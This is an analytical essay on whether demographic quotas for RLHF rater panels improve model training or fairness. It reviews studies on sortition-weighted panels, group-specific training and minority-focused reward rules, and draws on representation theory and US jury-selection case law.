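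The winning panel roughly matched American adults in age, religion and education, but only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's recruitment in the United States, and 27 came from Britain. It still beat the American subset on a test based on rules written by Americans. Matching seven traits may matter more than living in the country, especially as the American subset matched only three. But the experiment cannot separate that explanation from the smaller number of raters or from luck.

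The most useful comparison would be with a panel of 145 people drawn at random from the same pool. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* mentions random baselines but reports no result for one in its main text or appendices. If a random panel's model also beat the full pool's model about 60 per cent of the time, the quotas would explain little of the win.

The test may not be very sensitive to demographics either. Most groups presumably accept rules that do well in a public vote, so how well a model follows them may not depend much on whose feedback trained it. GPT-5.2 also wrote the questions and judged the answers. Its rankings were largely consistent with one another, but no Americans ranked the answers for comparison.

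### Training on one group's ratings

A more extreme change is to leave one group out of the panel altogether. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did this with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them on five qualities, for 27,375 ratings in total. The responses were drawn at random from a collection of 1,761 and came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive.

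The groups differed modestly in their ratings. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did. This figure refers to odds, so if women called a response toxic half the time, men would do so about 45 per cent of the time. Black raters found responses more emotionally aware than white raters did, and conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did. Black and white raters did not differ detectably on toxicity, although they do in the datasets on offence and harm that best support such a difference, possibly because this study used a narrow range of prompts.

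Ali and colleagues then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black raters. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked each as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). The researchers also varied technical choices, such as the rating scale and how they handled disagreement between raters.

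The table shows how much the two versions in each comparison differ, averaged over the seven models. The differences for technical choices come from subtracting the published effects.

| Comparison | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | none detected |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | none detected | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters' ratings | none detected | 0.046 |
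| Five-point or three-point scale | 0.017 | not tested |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 | not tested |
| Every rating or the average for each response | 0.013 | not tested |
| Every rating or the majority's verdict | 0.084 | not tested |
| Direct preference optimisation or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

(GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several responses to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.)

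On toxicity, replacing all the women with men mattered less than each of three other changes: switching to a two-point scale, keeping only the majority's verdict, and changing the training method. It mattered more than choosing between a five-point and a three-point scale. On emotional awareness, the differences between groups were almost as large as the difference between training methods. So composition can matter about as much as some ordinary engineering decisions, at least when the two panels share no members.

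Real panels are seldom that lopsided. If a model's toxicity changes in proportion to the panel's mix, as a panel's average does in the composition-bias formula, then moving from 50 to 80 per cent women would change it by about 0.01. That is about a quarter of the difference between using a five-point and a two-point scale. A developer mainly concerned with the average toxicity of the model's responses would do better to collect finer ratings and keep all of them than to fill the last cells of a quota.

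Ali and colleagues describe the effects as consistent across seven models, but all seven learned from the same ratings. Each rater saw five randomly drawn responses, so the groups mostly rated different texts. The study had 138 Black raters, who gave 690 ratings for each quality. If an equal number of white raters' ratings were spread randomly across the collection, only about a third of the responses rated by one group would also have been rated by the other. One group might, by luck, have drawn responses that teach emotional awareness better, and all seven models would then have shown the same difference. The p-values show that the result would probably hold for another model trained on these ratings, but not that it would hold for new raters.

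To measure how large such accidental differences are, the researchers could have divided white raters into two random groups, trained the seven models on each, and compared the results. They report no such comparison. There is still some reason to think the gender effect is real, because women rated the responses as more toxic than men did and, as one would predict, the models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic text.

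The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Black and conservative raters gave the original responses higher marks for it, yet models trained on their ratings got lower marks from GPT-4o-mini. Perhaps training on generous ratings leads a model to produce ordinary responses, or perhaps these raters see emotional awareness that GPT-4o-mini's scores don't capture. The researchers compared those scores with two experts' scores on 50 responses and found 85 per cent agreement, but they did not ask Black or conservative raters to judge the trained models. The study therefore leaves open the question most important to defenders of quotas, whether people prefer a model trained on their own group's ratings.

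### Many panels of each kind

A researcher could isolate the effect of quotas by drawing many quota panels and many random panels of the same size from one pool of raters, then training the same base model on each panel with the same number of pairs and steps. Every resulting model would be compared with one fixed reference model. Luck and repetition would affect both kinds of panel alike, so a lasting difference between their average win rates would be due to the quotas. The spread in win rates among panels of the same kind would provide the margin of error that the existing studies lack.

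Suppose the win rates of models trained on panels of the same kind have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Twenty panels of each kind would then be enough to detect a difference of about 4.4 points with 80 per cent probability. Detecting a difference of two points, like the one between the reweighted and unweighted versions, would take about 100 of each. That is a lot of training runs, but all the runs in the quota experiment were done on a single graphics processor, and the smallest model would be enough for a first study. Training twice on some of the panels would show how much of the spread comes from the training and how much from the raters.

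PRISM is probably too small for this experiment with panels of 145. That was the largest panel that could meet the quotas, so people from the scarcest groups would be on nearly every quota panel. The panels would resemble one another, and one unusual person could influence almost all of them. Smaller panels or a larger pool would avoid this. Having everyone rate the same responses would also help, because panels could then differ only in their members' judgements.

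The researcher would have to draw the random panels from the pool of volunteers that a developer would otherwise use. Since quotas have more to correct in a skewed pool, repeating the experiment with pools with different demographic mixes would show how skewed a pool has to be before quotas noticeably improve the model. To judge the models, the researcher could recruit people from each demographic group who had sat on none of the panels, and report each group's preferences separately, since opposite changes in different groups could cancel out in an average.

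## Fairness to small groups

A chatbot can please the public on average while failing a group that makes up 2% of it. Defenders of quotas therefore argue that fairness requires developers to consult small groups, even if demographic traits explain little of the variation in ratings across a whole dataset. This is a good reason to consult small groups, but a proportional quota recruits too few of their members to do it well.

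### What R² misses

Suppose raters judge whether a joke about a religious minority is harmful. The minority makes up 2 per cent of the population, and 80 per cent of its members call the joke harmful, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. When a group with population share p differs from everyone else by d on a yes-or-no question, and ȳ is the overall share of yes answers,

$$R^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

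In this case R² is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.3² divided by 0.25, so a 30-point disagreement accounts for only about 0.7 per cent of the variance. Two halves of the population that differed by 8.4 points would give the same figure. Even if every member of the minority called the joke harmful, R² would be only about 2 per cent, because the group is so small.

The 30-point gap is invented, and the measured gaps between Black and white raters are much smaller. But few datasets contain enough raters from groups as small as 2 per cent to show whether such large gaps are common, and a low R² for a whole dataset can't show this either.

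### Different demands for fairness

People who appeal to fairness may want different things. One is that no group be missing from the data. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, note that a random draw can leave a group out by chance. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population, a random panel of 100 has about a 13 per cent chance of including none of its members. A random panel of 1,000 will almost always include some, but if the panel is drawn from volunteers and only two in every thousand of them belong to the group, it will have about two members from the group. A proportional quota would raise that to 20.

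Another demand is that the finished model should not serve one group much worse than others. Giving a group its full share of the panel doesn't guarantee this, because everyone else can outvote it. A group with no raters may still be well served if its members want what most people want.

A third demand is that the people whom harmful content targets should have a special say in judging it. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig and colleagues argue that these people suffer most of the harm and are likely to know most about it from experience. Neither reason applies to a recipe or a meeting summary, so this demand covers far fewer ratings than a panel-wide quota does.

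### Asking the people a text targets

Fleisig and colleagues tried to predict what the targets of an offensive text would think of it. They used about 107,000 social media comments, each rated for offensiveness from 0 to 4 by five Americans. With so few raters per comment, a group that makes up 2 per cent of raters would have no rater on about 90 per cent of comments.

The researchers trained two programs, both small by current standards. One identifies the group a comment targets. The other predicts how a particular rater would score the comment, given the rater's demographic traits and answers to a short survey about their life online. Together they estimate how offensive the targeted group would find the comment. The average error in predicting that group's mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a program given no information about the raters.

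This 22 per cent improvement is substantial, but the test was lenient. Fleisig and colleagues compared the predictions with ratings from whichever group the first program had named, so naming the wrong group did not count as an error. In a separate check of 100 comments, the program named exactly the right groups 58 per cent of the time and was at least partly right 81 per cent of the time. Survey answers also contributed to the gain, alongside demographic traits. Across all raters, either kind of information alone cut the error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, and the two together cut it to 0.69.

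*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used the same comments but let the developer choose the judges. The developer assigns the 12 seats of an imaginary jury by trait, for instance six to women and six to men. A program trained on every rater's scores then draws real raters from the dataset who match those traits and predicts how each would score the comment. It averages the 12 scores, repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median result as the verdict. The developer can also vary the jury by subject, for instance by giving women more seats when a comment is about women.

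Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. On average, the share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times that in the dataset. The juries' decisions on whether a comment was toxic differed from those of a standard classifier trained on combined ratings in about 14 per cent of cases, mostly on comments that had divided the original raters more than usual. Because the classifier is a different program, some decisions would probably have differed even if the juries had matched the dataset's mix, and the researchers don't report how many.

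A standard classifier was less accurate for a smaller group, with an average error of 0.83 points for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. The jury program reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65, nearly closing the gap, but mainly by using information about individual raters. Across all raters, using their groups lowered the error from 0.90 to 0.81, and using their individual identities lowered it to 0.61. This fits the sceptic's view that people differ more within groups than between them.

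Both methods still require recruiting people from small groups. Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4 per cent of the seats that moderators had specified, because the dataset contained too few people with the requested combination of traits. Fleisig and colleagues write that their predictions are "no substitute for adequate representation" in the data, and suggest using them to find comments that a developer should ask more people from a particular community to rate.

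### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also protect a group by changing how they combine ratings. Ordinary training maximises the average reward across all comparisons, so a group that supplies 2 per cent of them has little influence. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, instead builds a separate reward model for each group and trains the chatbot to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards.

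This rule needs good data on the group it is meant to protect. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested it on a small model that completed film reviews. They simulated a majority that wanted short reviews and a minority that wanted positive ones and, to a lesser extent, short ones. The table shows how well the trained model's reviews suited the minority as the minority's share of the data varied. A model trained with perfect knowledge of both groups' tastes scored 0.808.

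| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |

In a similar task, the minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before MaxMin-RLHF worked roughly as well for it as for the majority. The researchers' own method, SharedRep-RLHF, learns what the groups have in common from everyone's ratings, so it needs the minority's ratings only to learn what is specific to that group. When the minority supplied 1 per cent of the data, SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF did with 20 per cent.

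The results for school mathematics problems were less clear. SharedRep-RLHF did better when the minority's share was 10 per cent or less and worse at 15 and 20 per cent. MaxMin-RLHF scored 0.239 at 1 per cent but 0.137 at 5 per cent, which suggests that chance had a large effect on the training runs. Both tasks also used formulas instead of raters, and real groups may have less or more in common than Mukherjee and colleagues assumed.

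Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared three rules for combining groups' rewards. One uses the average, another uses the lowest, and their own gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. If h is a group's running score from 0 to 1, its weight is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{1-h}{0.1}\right)$$

A group with a score of 0.7 therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group with a score of 0.8. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the rule returns to a plain average. The researchers trained three small models to predict how people in different countries, or in different American demographic groups, answer survey questions. Their rule improved the worst-served group's result by up to 28 per cent compared with averaging, usually without lowering the average result. But on one American task, the smallest model scored lower on average under this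 rule (0.780) than under the rule that uses only the lowest reward (0.823).

These gains are weak evidence about live rater panels, because the rewards came from a program that estimated each group's survey answers. The plain average in this comparison was also an average over groups, so a small country already counted as much as a large one. A developer who counts each rater once gives small groups much less weight.

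The worst-served group is not always small. Srewa and colleagues plotted one model's scores for eight American groups, and men had the lowest score under the new rule. A developer who wants to protect minorities in particular would have to write that into the rule.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that the opposite choice, training on the best-served group's reward, can raise average scores while the worst-served group's result collapses, which is the outcome these methods guard against.

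Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put the protection in the reward model. They trained it on the PRISM data under a constraint, such as that it should agree with different groups' choices to about the same degree. They prove a limit on how far the finished reward model can stray from this goal, and one part of the limit is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\min}}}$$

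where n_min is the amount of data from the smallest group. Four times as much data from that group halves this part of the limit, while more data from everyone else leaves it unchanged. Choi and colleagues conclude that the guarantee requires balanced data collection.

In their main test, one version of the constraint reduced a small model's reliance on stereotypes in ambiguous questions from 14.7 to 6.8 on a standard bias score. The baseline was the original language model, not a reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint, so the training data may explain part of the drop. Less stereotyping also does not show that members of small groups like the responses better, and none of these three studies asked them.

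### Twenty raters in a thousand

A proportional quota gives the religious minority 20 places on a panel of 1,000. Even if all 20 agree, they can change the majority's verdict only when the other 980 raters are within 20 votes of a tie. Leaving them out would lower the share who call the joke harmful from 50.6 to 50 per cent, and that 0.6-point change is much smaller than the panel's standard error of 1.6 points.

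Twenty people are also too few to measure the minority's opinion well. On a question that splits the minority evenly, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a 10-point gap between the minority and everyone else could go undetected.

Oversampling solves the measurement problem with little loss of precision overall. In the table, the panel stays at 1,000 but the minority gets more of the places, and the overall result is reweighted so that the group still counts for 2 per cent of it. The last column gives the size of a random sample that would measure the whole population equally well.

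| Raters from the 2% group | Standard error for the group | Equivalent random sample for the overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 934 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 832 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 520 |

With 100 raters from the minority, the error for the group falls by more than half, and the overall result loses little precision. A developer using a proportional quota would need a panel of 5,000 to get that many. But oversampling many groups leaves less room for everyone else. Ten such groups with 100 raters each would fill the whole 1,000-person panel, though together they make up only a fifth of the population.

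Oversampling alone doesn't give the minority more influence, because reweighting returns its share of the total to 2 per cent. The developer also has to act on the better measurement. The simplest step is to publish the group's results separately, so that readers can see when the people a response concerns object to it, even if its average rating is acceptable. A stronger step is to change the decision rule, for instance by sending a response to human reviewers whenever 70 per cent of raters from the group it targets call it harmful. If the group is evenly divided, 20 raters will reach that threshold by chance about 6 per cent of the time, while 100 raters almost never will.

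The demand that no group be missing supports a quota, but only as a minimum number of raters for each group. The demands for equal service and for a special say both require more raters than a small group's proportional share. A developer who fills a 2 per cent quota exactly and then averages all the ratings has done very little for that group.

### Objections

People in any group disagree, so a few members can't speak for all of them. Ebadian and Micha point out that separate quotas for gender, race and income may still miss high-income Black women. Recruiting 100 people instead of 20 makes such gaps less likely but doesn't reduce self-selection. Developers can also report how much a group's members disagree. If 55 per cent of a group call a response harmful, saying that the group objects to it would be misleading.

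Oversampling also places a larger burden on members of small groups. If a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population fills 100 of the 1,000 places, its members receive requests more than five times as often as everyone else. If the task is to judge abuse, they spend that time reading attacks on themselves. Higher pay and a limit on requests would help. Predictive methods such as *Jury Learning* would also help, because a person who has rated a few dozen comments does not have to read every later one. However, a developer might then stop asking people altogether and rely on a program's guesses about them. Using the program only to choose which texts to show to people seems a reasonable compromise.

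To oversample a group, a recruiter has to know who belongs to it, and some traits are dangerous to record. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker could link leaked records to identify raters and learn, for example, their sexual orientation. Fleisig and colleagues add that members of a seriously persecuted group may not be safe identifying themselves at all. Removing names offers little protection. In the data Fleisig and colleagues used, more than 91 per cent of the distinct combinations of traits and survey answers each matched only one rater.

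Developers can collect less demographic data. Fleisig and colleagues found that a rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem together predicted ratings about as well as the full list of demographic traits. Developers who only want to predict ratings could therefore skip questions about sexuality and religion. A recruiter who needs gay or Muslim raters would still have to ask, but could ask only about the trait the task requires and delete the answers afterwards. Even that may be too risky in a country that persecutes the group.

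The hardest objection is that giving some people extra weight means giving others less. Ebadian and Micha treat an equal chance of a place as basic to fair selection, and define proportional representation so that a group with 2 per cent of the population can claim 2 per cent of the seats. By that standard, 100 places for the minority is far too many.

This objection is stronger against some remedies than others. Oversampling with reweighting gives people unequal chances of being asked but equal weight in the overall result, so the extra raters add information without adding votes. A rule that maximises the lowest group's reward overrides equal weight, sometimes with large losses for everyone else. Suppose one model would score 80 with the majority and 40 with a 2 per cent minority, and another would score 55 and 50. The rule picks the second model, so out of every 100 people, 98 lose 25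 points each and two gain 10 each.

Few people would accept that trade for the tone of a cooking answer. It is easier to defend when the lower score means that a chatbot insults the minority, because an insult is worse than a slightly duller reply, and a rating scale may not capture the difference. The case for weighting raters equally is also weaker when they are giving evidence about a harm. When the question is whether a joke hurts members of a religious minority, the 980 people outside it are mostly guessing how someone else would feel.

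## The argument that representativeness confers legitimacy

A defender of quotas can accept that demographic traits predict almost nothing about ratings and still reject the sceptic's second step, that quotas exist to capture variation. People may be entitled to a panel that resembles the public, or to a fair chance of sitting on it, whatever the panel decides. This argument is about normative legitimacy (whether people should accept a procedure), not perceived legitimacy (whether they do, which surveys can measure). Political theory and jury law give good reasons not to exclude a group, but much weaker reasons to fill demographic quotas with volunteers.

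### Standing for the public and acting for it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin wrote in 1967 that to represent is to "make present again". Pitkin later gave the example of a map, which makes a city or a mountain present without doing anything on its behalf. She called this kind of representation "standing for". An elected politician makes voters present by speaking and voting for them, which she called "acting for". *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* explains the distinction by comparing a picture with an elected representative.

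A rater panel can stand for the public by resembling it, but it doesn't act for the public in Pitkin's sense, because the public never authorised it and cannot vote it out.

Pitkin doubted that resemblance alone could make anyone a good representative. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) quotes her complaint that descriptive representation leaves "no room" for "leadership, initiative or creative action". Pitkin accepted that an assembly resembling the public could supply information but thought governing required more. Mansbridge, who had studied New England town meetings, replied that a random sample of citizens could also produce some leadership, though probably less than elected politicians do.

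Pitkin's doubt matters less for rater panels than for parliaments, since nobody expects raters to lead. A developer who wants to know which responses people prefer needs only a panel that accurately reflects public opinion. But knowing public opinion doesn't oblige the developer to act on it, so anyone defending the panel's choices as authoritative needs a further argument.

### Why a group might want its own members present

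Anne Phillips's *The Politics of Presence* (1995) makes the best-known case for having members of excluded groups in the legislature. One of her four main arguments, as Mansbridge reports them, is that parties offer voters ideas in packages. If no party's package includes a group's concern, members of the group cannot vote for it, so they need people of their own in the legislature to raise it. Another is that bringing in excluded groups can widen the range of policies under discussion.

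Both arguments are about who shapes the options, but most raters only choose between responses that a chatbot has already written. Phillips's reasoning therefore fits a project like PRISM, in which participants wrote their own prompts, better than one in which raters compare responses to other people's prompts. It also supports recruiting a wider range of people to write prompts and example answers.

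Mansbridge is more selective. She argues that disadvantaged groups gain from having their own members as representatives in at least four situations.

| Situation | What a representative from the group can do | What a rater from the group can do |
|---|---|---|
| The group distrusts those who have dominated it | Talk more openly with constituents | Little, since raters have no constituents |
| The group's interests on an issue are still taking shape | Notice problems and speak from experience | Judge the responses on the screen |
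| Others have long treated the group as unfit to rule | Show that its members can govern | Little, since raters are anonymous |
| Past discrimination has weakened the group's acceptance of government | Strengthen its attachment to the political system | Perhaps help, if the group hears about the panel |

Representatives serve their group's interests better in the first two situations. The last two have benefits separate from those interests, and the fourth concerns perceived legitimacy.

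An example of the second situation occurred in the US Senate in 1993. Jesse Helms had proposed an amendment to an unrelated bill that would renew a design patent for the United Daughters of the Confederacy, whose emblem included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes to defeat the amendment. No party had a position on the patent, and she had presumably never campaigned on it. Mansbridge argues that her experience made her more likely than even a progressive white senator to notice the flag and take offence.

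When an issue is new, Mansbridge writes, voters often do best to pick someone like themselves and trust that person to react as they would. This seems to fit rater panels well, since few people have settled opinions about how a chatbot should answer a grieving user. But she adds that it works only to the extent that the visible traits go along with the voters' interests. That is a claim about prediction, so her argument for rater panels depends on the evidence about how well traits predict ratings. Raters also can't raise a matter that others have missed and change their minds, as Moseley-Braun did. A rater who notices something offensive can only mark the response down.

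Mansbridge says that resemblance matters far more for deliberation, in which representatives exchange reasons, than for aggregation, in which they add up votes. A right-handed politician who will lose the next election by ignoring left-handed voters has enough reason to vote as they wish. Rater panels only aggregate, so most of her argument does not apply to them. But raters don't face the elections that make resemblance unnecessary for politicians, so a defender of representative panels could answer that resemblance is the public's only assurance that raters will reflect its preferences. That assurance is weak if people who share a rater's age and ethnicity don't share the rater's preferences.

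### Which groups have a claim

Critics of descriptive representation often ask why a legislature should match its population on race or sex but not on hair colour. Mansbridge answers that a group needs a voice in deliberation when its perspective is relevant to the decision, and needs votes when its interests conflict with other people's. Left-handers, for example, have a relevant perspective on the design of surgical instruments.

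She suggests three questions for deciding when to take special steps to raise a group's numbers. What in the existing process keeps the group's share below what chance would produce? Do its members think they can represent themselves adequately? Have dominant groups ever deliberately made it hard or illegal for them to do so? A group that the law once barred from voting is a strong candidate for such steps.

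On a rater panel, these questions point to different traits from those that matter statistically. Age shifted the HUMAINE rankings more than ethnicity or politics did, but no American law barred people from voting for being over 55. Women were long denied the vote, yet men and women differ only slightly in most of the rating data. Both considerations apply to ethnicity, since Black Americans were historically excluded and there is evidence that Black and white raters differ somewhat on offence and harm. A developer who can set quotas on only two traits might choose age and ethnicity for accuracy but sex and ethnicity for legitimacy. The standard set of age, sex and ethnicity mixes the two purposes.

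It also doesn't follow that each group needs its exact share. Mansbridge writes that, in theory, one person is enough to bring a perspective into a deliberation. She gives four reasons for wanting more in practice: members of a group develop ideas together, they speak up more readily when they are not alone, they can spread out over several committees, and they disagree among themselves. Only the last applies to raters who never meet. It supports having many raters from a group, because the more a group's members disagree, the more of them a panel needs. The weakness of demographic prediction therefore helps the defender's case.

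*Should Workers Represent Workers?* (Mansbridge 2015) counts money taken from other worthy uses among the costs of descriptive representation, and holds that this cost is more worth paying in some historical contexts than in others. By that standard, a company might reasonably pay for quotas on a panel that judges racist abuse but not on one that judges summaries of meetings.

### Lotteries and equal chances

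Sortition, the choice of a panel by lottery, has two justifications. The first is that a large random panel will roughly resemble the public. The second is that a lottery gives everyone the same chance of a place, so nobody's claim to a say counts for more than anyone else's. This justification would hold even if everyone had identical opinions, so evidence that demographic traits predict little does not weaken it.

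Real lotteries are more complicated, because most people decline to take part. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes the usual procedure for citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to propose policy. Organisers invite a large random sample of the population. An algorithm then draws a panel by lottery from those who accept, subject to quotas, for example exactly 50 women among 100 members and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree.

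Quotas give people in the pool unequal chances of being selected, but they can make those chances more equal across the population. In an invented example, organisers want a panel of 100 in a country where 30 per cent of adults are graduates, and graduates are more likely than others to accept an invitation.

| | Graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| People who accept | 300 | 200 |
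| Places on the panel | 30 | 70 |
| Chance of a place for someone who accepts | 10% | 35% |
| Average chance of a place for someone invited | 1% | 1% |

A graduate in the pool is much less likely to get a place than a non-graduate. From the start of the process, however, the two groups have the same average chance, and because the invitations were random, so do graduates and non-graduates in the country as a whole. (Within each group, people who would always refuse still have no chance of serving, but they did at least get an offer.)

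A quota panel recruited on a platform like Prolific omits the step in the first row of the table, drawing names from the population. The panel may resemble the public on age, sex and ethnicity as well as a citizens' assembly does, but a person who never heard of the platform had no chance of joining. Such a panel therefore lacks sortition's second justification, that everyone has a chance of being selected. It has only the first, resemblance to the public, which is the one that weak prediction undermines.

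Random selection also limits the organiser's discretion. De Azevedo and Gölz cite philosophers who value lotteries because they keep improper reasons out of a choice between equally acceptable options, and because an unpredictable panel is harder to bribe. Giving everyone an equal chance of selection doesn't guarantee these benefits. An organiser could split a pool of 200 into two panels of 100, with the government's supporters in one and its critics in the other, and toss a coin to choose between them. Everyone would have a 50 per cent chance, but the organiser would have decided who sat with whom. De Azevedo and Gölz therefore propose drawing with equal probability from all the panels that meet the quotas. Their algorithm managed this for 78 of 86 real selection problems.

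*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, which trained Llama models on a quota panel's preferences, did use a lottery, and its researchers call the result a "democratic jury". The lottery gave some protection against favouritism among PRISM's volunteers, but nobody else could be selected.

### Juries from a fair cross-section

The most developed answer to why a group should take part if its members don't think alike comes from American jury law. In a criminal trial, officials summon a pool of potential jurors from a list. Lawyers and the judge question them and remove some, and the trial jury comes from those who remain. In many places a separate grand jury has already decided whether to bring charges.

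In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Peters v. Kiff* (1972), a white man convicted of burglary in Georgia alleged that officials had systematically kept Black people off his grand jury and trial jury. Georgia argued that this had not harmed him because he was white. Six of the nine justices sided with the defendant but disagreed about why, so Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion, which two others joined, is a plurality opinion.

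Citing an 1880 decision, Marshall wrote that excluding a group from juries denies potential jurors an equal part in the administration of justice and marks the whole group as inferior, including members who don't want to serve. He wrote that it also injures defendants of any race, because jurors bring experiences whose relevance nobody can foresee. The jury loses "a perspective on human events that may have unsuspected importance", and he argued that one need not assume the excluded group would "consistently vote as a class" to reach this conclusion.

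Marshall then argued that nobody can establish which jury would have sat under a lawful system or how that jury would have decided, so a court has to choose who bears the uncertainty. He thought it better to let too many defendants challenge their juries than too few.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting with two colleagues, agreed that the exclusion was illegal and that juries benefit from the views of every part of the community. But he called the harm to this defendant "wholly speculative", since nobody had produced data showing that all-white juries were prejudiced against white defendants in cases unrelated to race. He also pointed out that, at the time of the trial, Georgia could have had the case decided without a jury by a single judge, who could not represent the full range of human experience.

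A sceptic could similarly argue that since a developer may have its own staff judge the responses, outside raters need not resemble the public. Marshall replied to Georgia that a state that uses a jury must select it properly, even if it was free not to have one. By the same reasoning, a developer need not consult the public, but if it says it has done so, it must not leave part of the public out.

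A clear majority of the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the broader principle three years later. *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975) concerned a rule that women could serve on juries only if they had filed a written request. Women made up 53 per cent of the people eligible in the district. Over about eleven months, officials in one parish drew 1,800 names for jury pools, and only 12 belonged to women. The pool of 175 for Billy Taylor's trial included no women. The Court held that the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees an impartial jury, requires officials to draw juries from a fair cross-section of the community.

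Justice Byron White's majority opinion relied on a passage from *Ballard v. United States* (1946). The *Ballard* majority conceded that neither women nor men vote as a class, and that having both on a jury might make no difference in a given case. Still, it wrote, "a flavor, a distinct quality is lost if either sex is excluded." Justice William Rehnquist, the lone dissenter in *Taylor*, said that this "smacks more of mysticism than of law". He added that doctors and lawyers presumably have distinct qualities too, yet the majority was content to let states exempt them.

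Rehnquist had found a real gap in the reasoning. If the lost quality affects verdicts, evidence should eventually reveal the effect, and if it never does, the defendant seems to have lost nothing. A footnote in White's opinion partly fills the gap by citing controlled studies as showing that women jurors' own perspectives influence deliberations and results. But that argument still depends on a difference between men and women as jurors. In the jury cases, only the arguments about equal participation and stigma don't depend on any difference between groups.

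### Representative pools and individual jurors

The *Taylor* majority required only that the jury pool be representative. "We impose no requirement that petit juries actually chosen must mirror the community," White wrote, referring to the juries that decide trials. If a group makes up 10 per cent of a perfectly representative pool, about 28 per cent of randomly drawn juries of 12 will include none of its members, and those juries are lawful. A federal statute of 1968, which White cited, combines the two justifications for sortition. It provides for juries "selected at random from a fair cross section of the community".

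Later decisions limited how lawyers can remove people from the pool. In American trials, each side may remove a certain number of potential jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not remove people this way because of their race, even if they suspect that Black jurors will favour a Black defendant. In *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994), a paternity case in which the state had removed men, the Court extended the ban to removals based on sex.

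These rules can look inconsistent, since officials must include women in the pool partly because women may bring something distinct, but a lawyer may not act on a guess about what a particular woman will bring. A difference between groups that is too small to help predict what one juror will bring could still matter over thousands of trials, which explains part of the inconsistency. The same distinction between groups and individuals separates a panel's average from one person's rating. The rules are otherwise consistent if both protect the same right not to lose the opportunity to serve because of race or sex.

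Demographic quotas for raters fit this entitlement badly. Once the quota for white women aged 30 to 40 is full, the recruiter turns the next one away because of her age, sex and ethnicity. There may be good reasons to do this, but they don't come from the jury cases, which support broad access and a random draw. A quota panel from an opt-in platform is carefully matched, but it is drawn from a skewed pool.

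*Taylor* also raises a problem for relying on volunteers. Louisiana allowed women to serve on juries but called only those who volunteered, and hardly any did. In *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to a state that summoned women but excused any who asked. The comparison isn't exact, since both states treated women differently from men, while a recruitment platform requires everyone to volunteer. But a developer who says that older people were free to sign up is making roughly the argument Louisiana made. If the rating software keeps them away, as it nearly did for some people over 55 in Community Alignment, fixing it would do more for equal access than a quota would.

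### How raters differ from jurors

Jurors have to reach a verdict together, so one juror with an unusual experience can change the minds of the other eleven. Raters work alone and a program combines their choices, so a perspective that only one rater in a hundred has will barely move the average, however important it is. Marshall's point about unsuspected importance is therefore much weaker for rater panels, unless someone at the company looks for unusual ratings and finds out what prompted them.

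Marshall's argument from uncertainty is also weaker for rater panels than for juries. A jury decides a case once and in private, but a developer has a record of every rating and can reweight a group, leave it out or recruit more of its members, then see what changes. Where such tests are possible, a developer doesn't need to presume harm. The argument still has some force for topics that nobody has tested and for groups with too few raters to analyse.

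Jurors, like raters, follow instructions, in their case a judge's instructions on the law. But White described the jury as a guard against arbitrary power, including that of an overzealous prosecutor or a biased judge. Raters offer no such protection against a developer, because they aren't independent of it. The company usually writes the question, sets the pay and decides which ratings to keep, and it may select raters for agreeing with its own researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

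Raters also may not know what they are deciding. HUMAINE hides the chatbots' names, a sensible way to prevent bias, so participants cannot tell whose product they are helping. Members of the "democratic jury" drawn from PRISM gave their ratings before the lottery took place, so they could not have rated with that role in mind. People can supply good evidence about their tastes without knowing how it will be used, but it is harder to see how they could exercise authority over a decision they don't know they are making.

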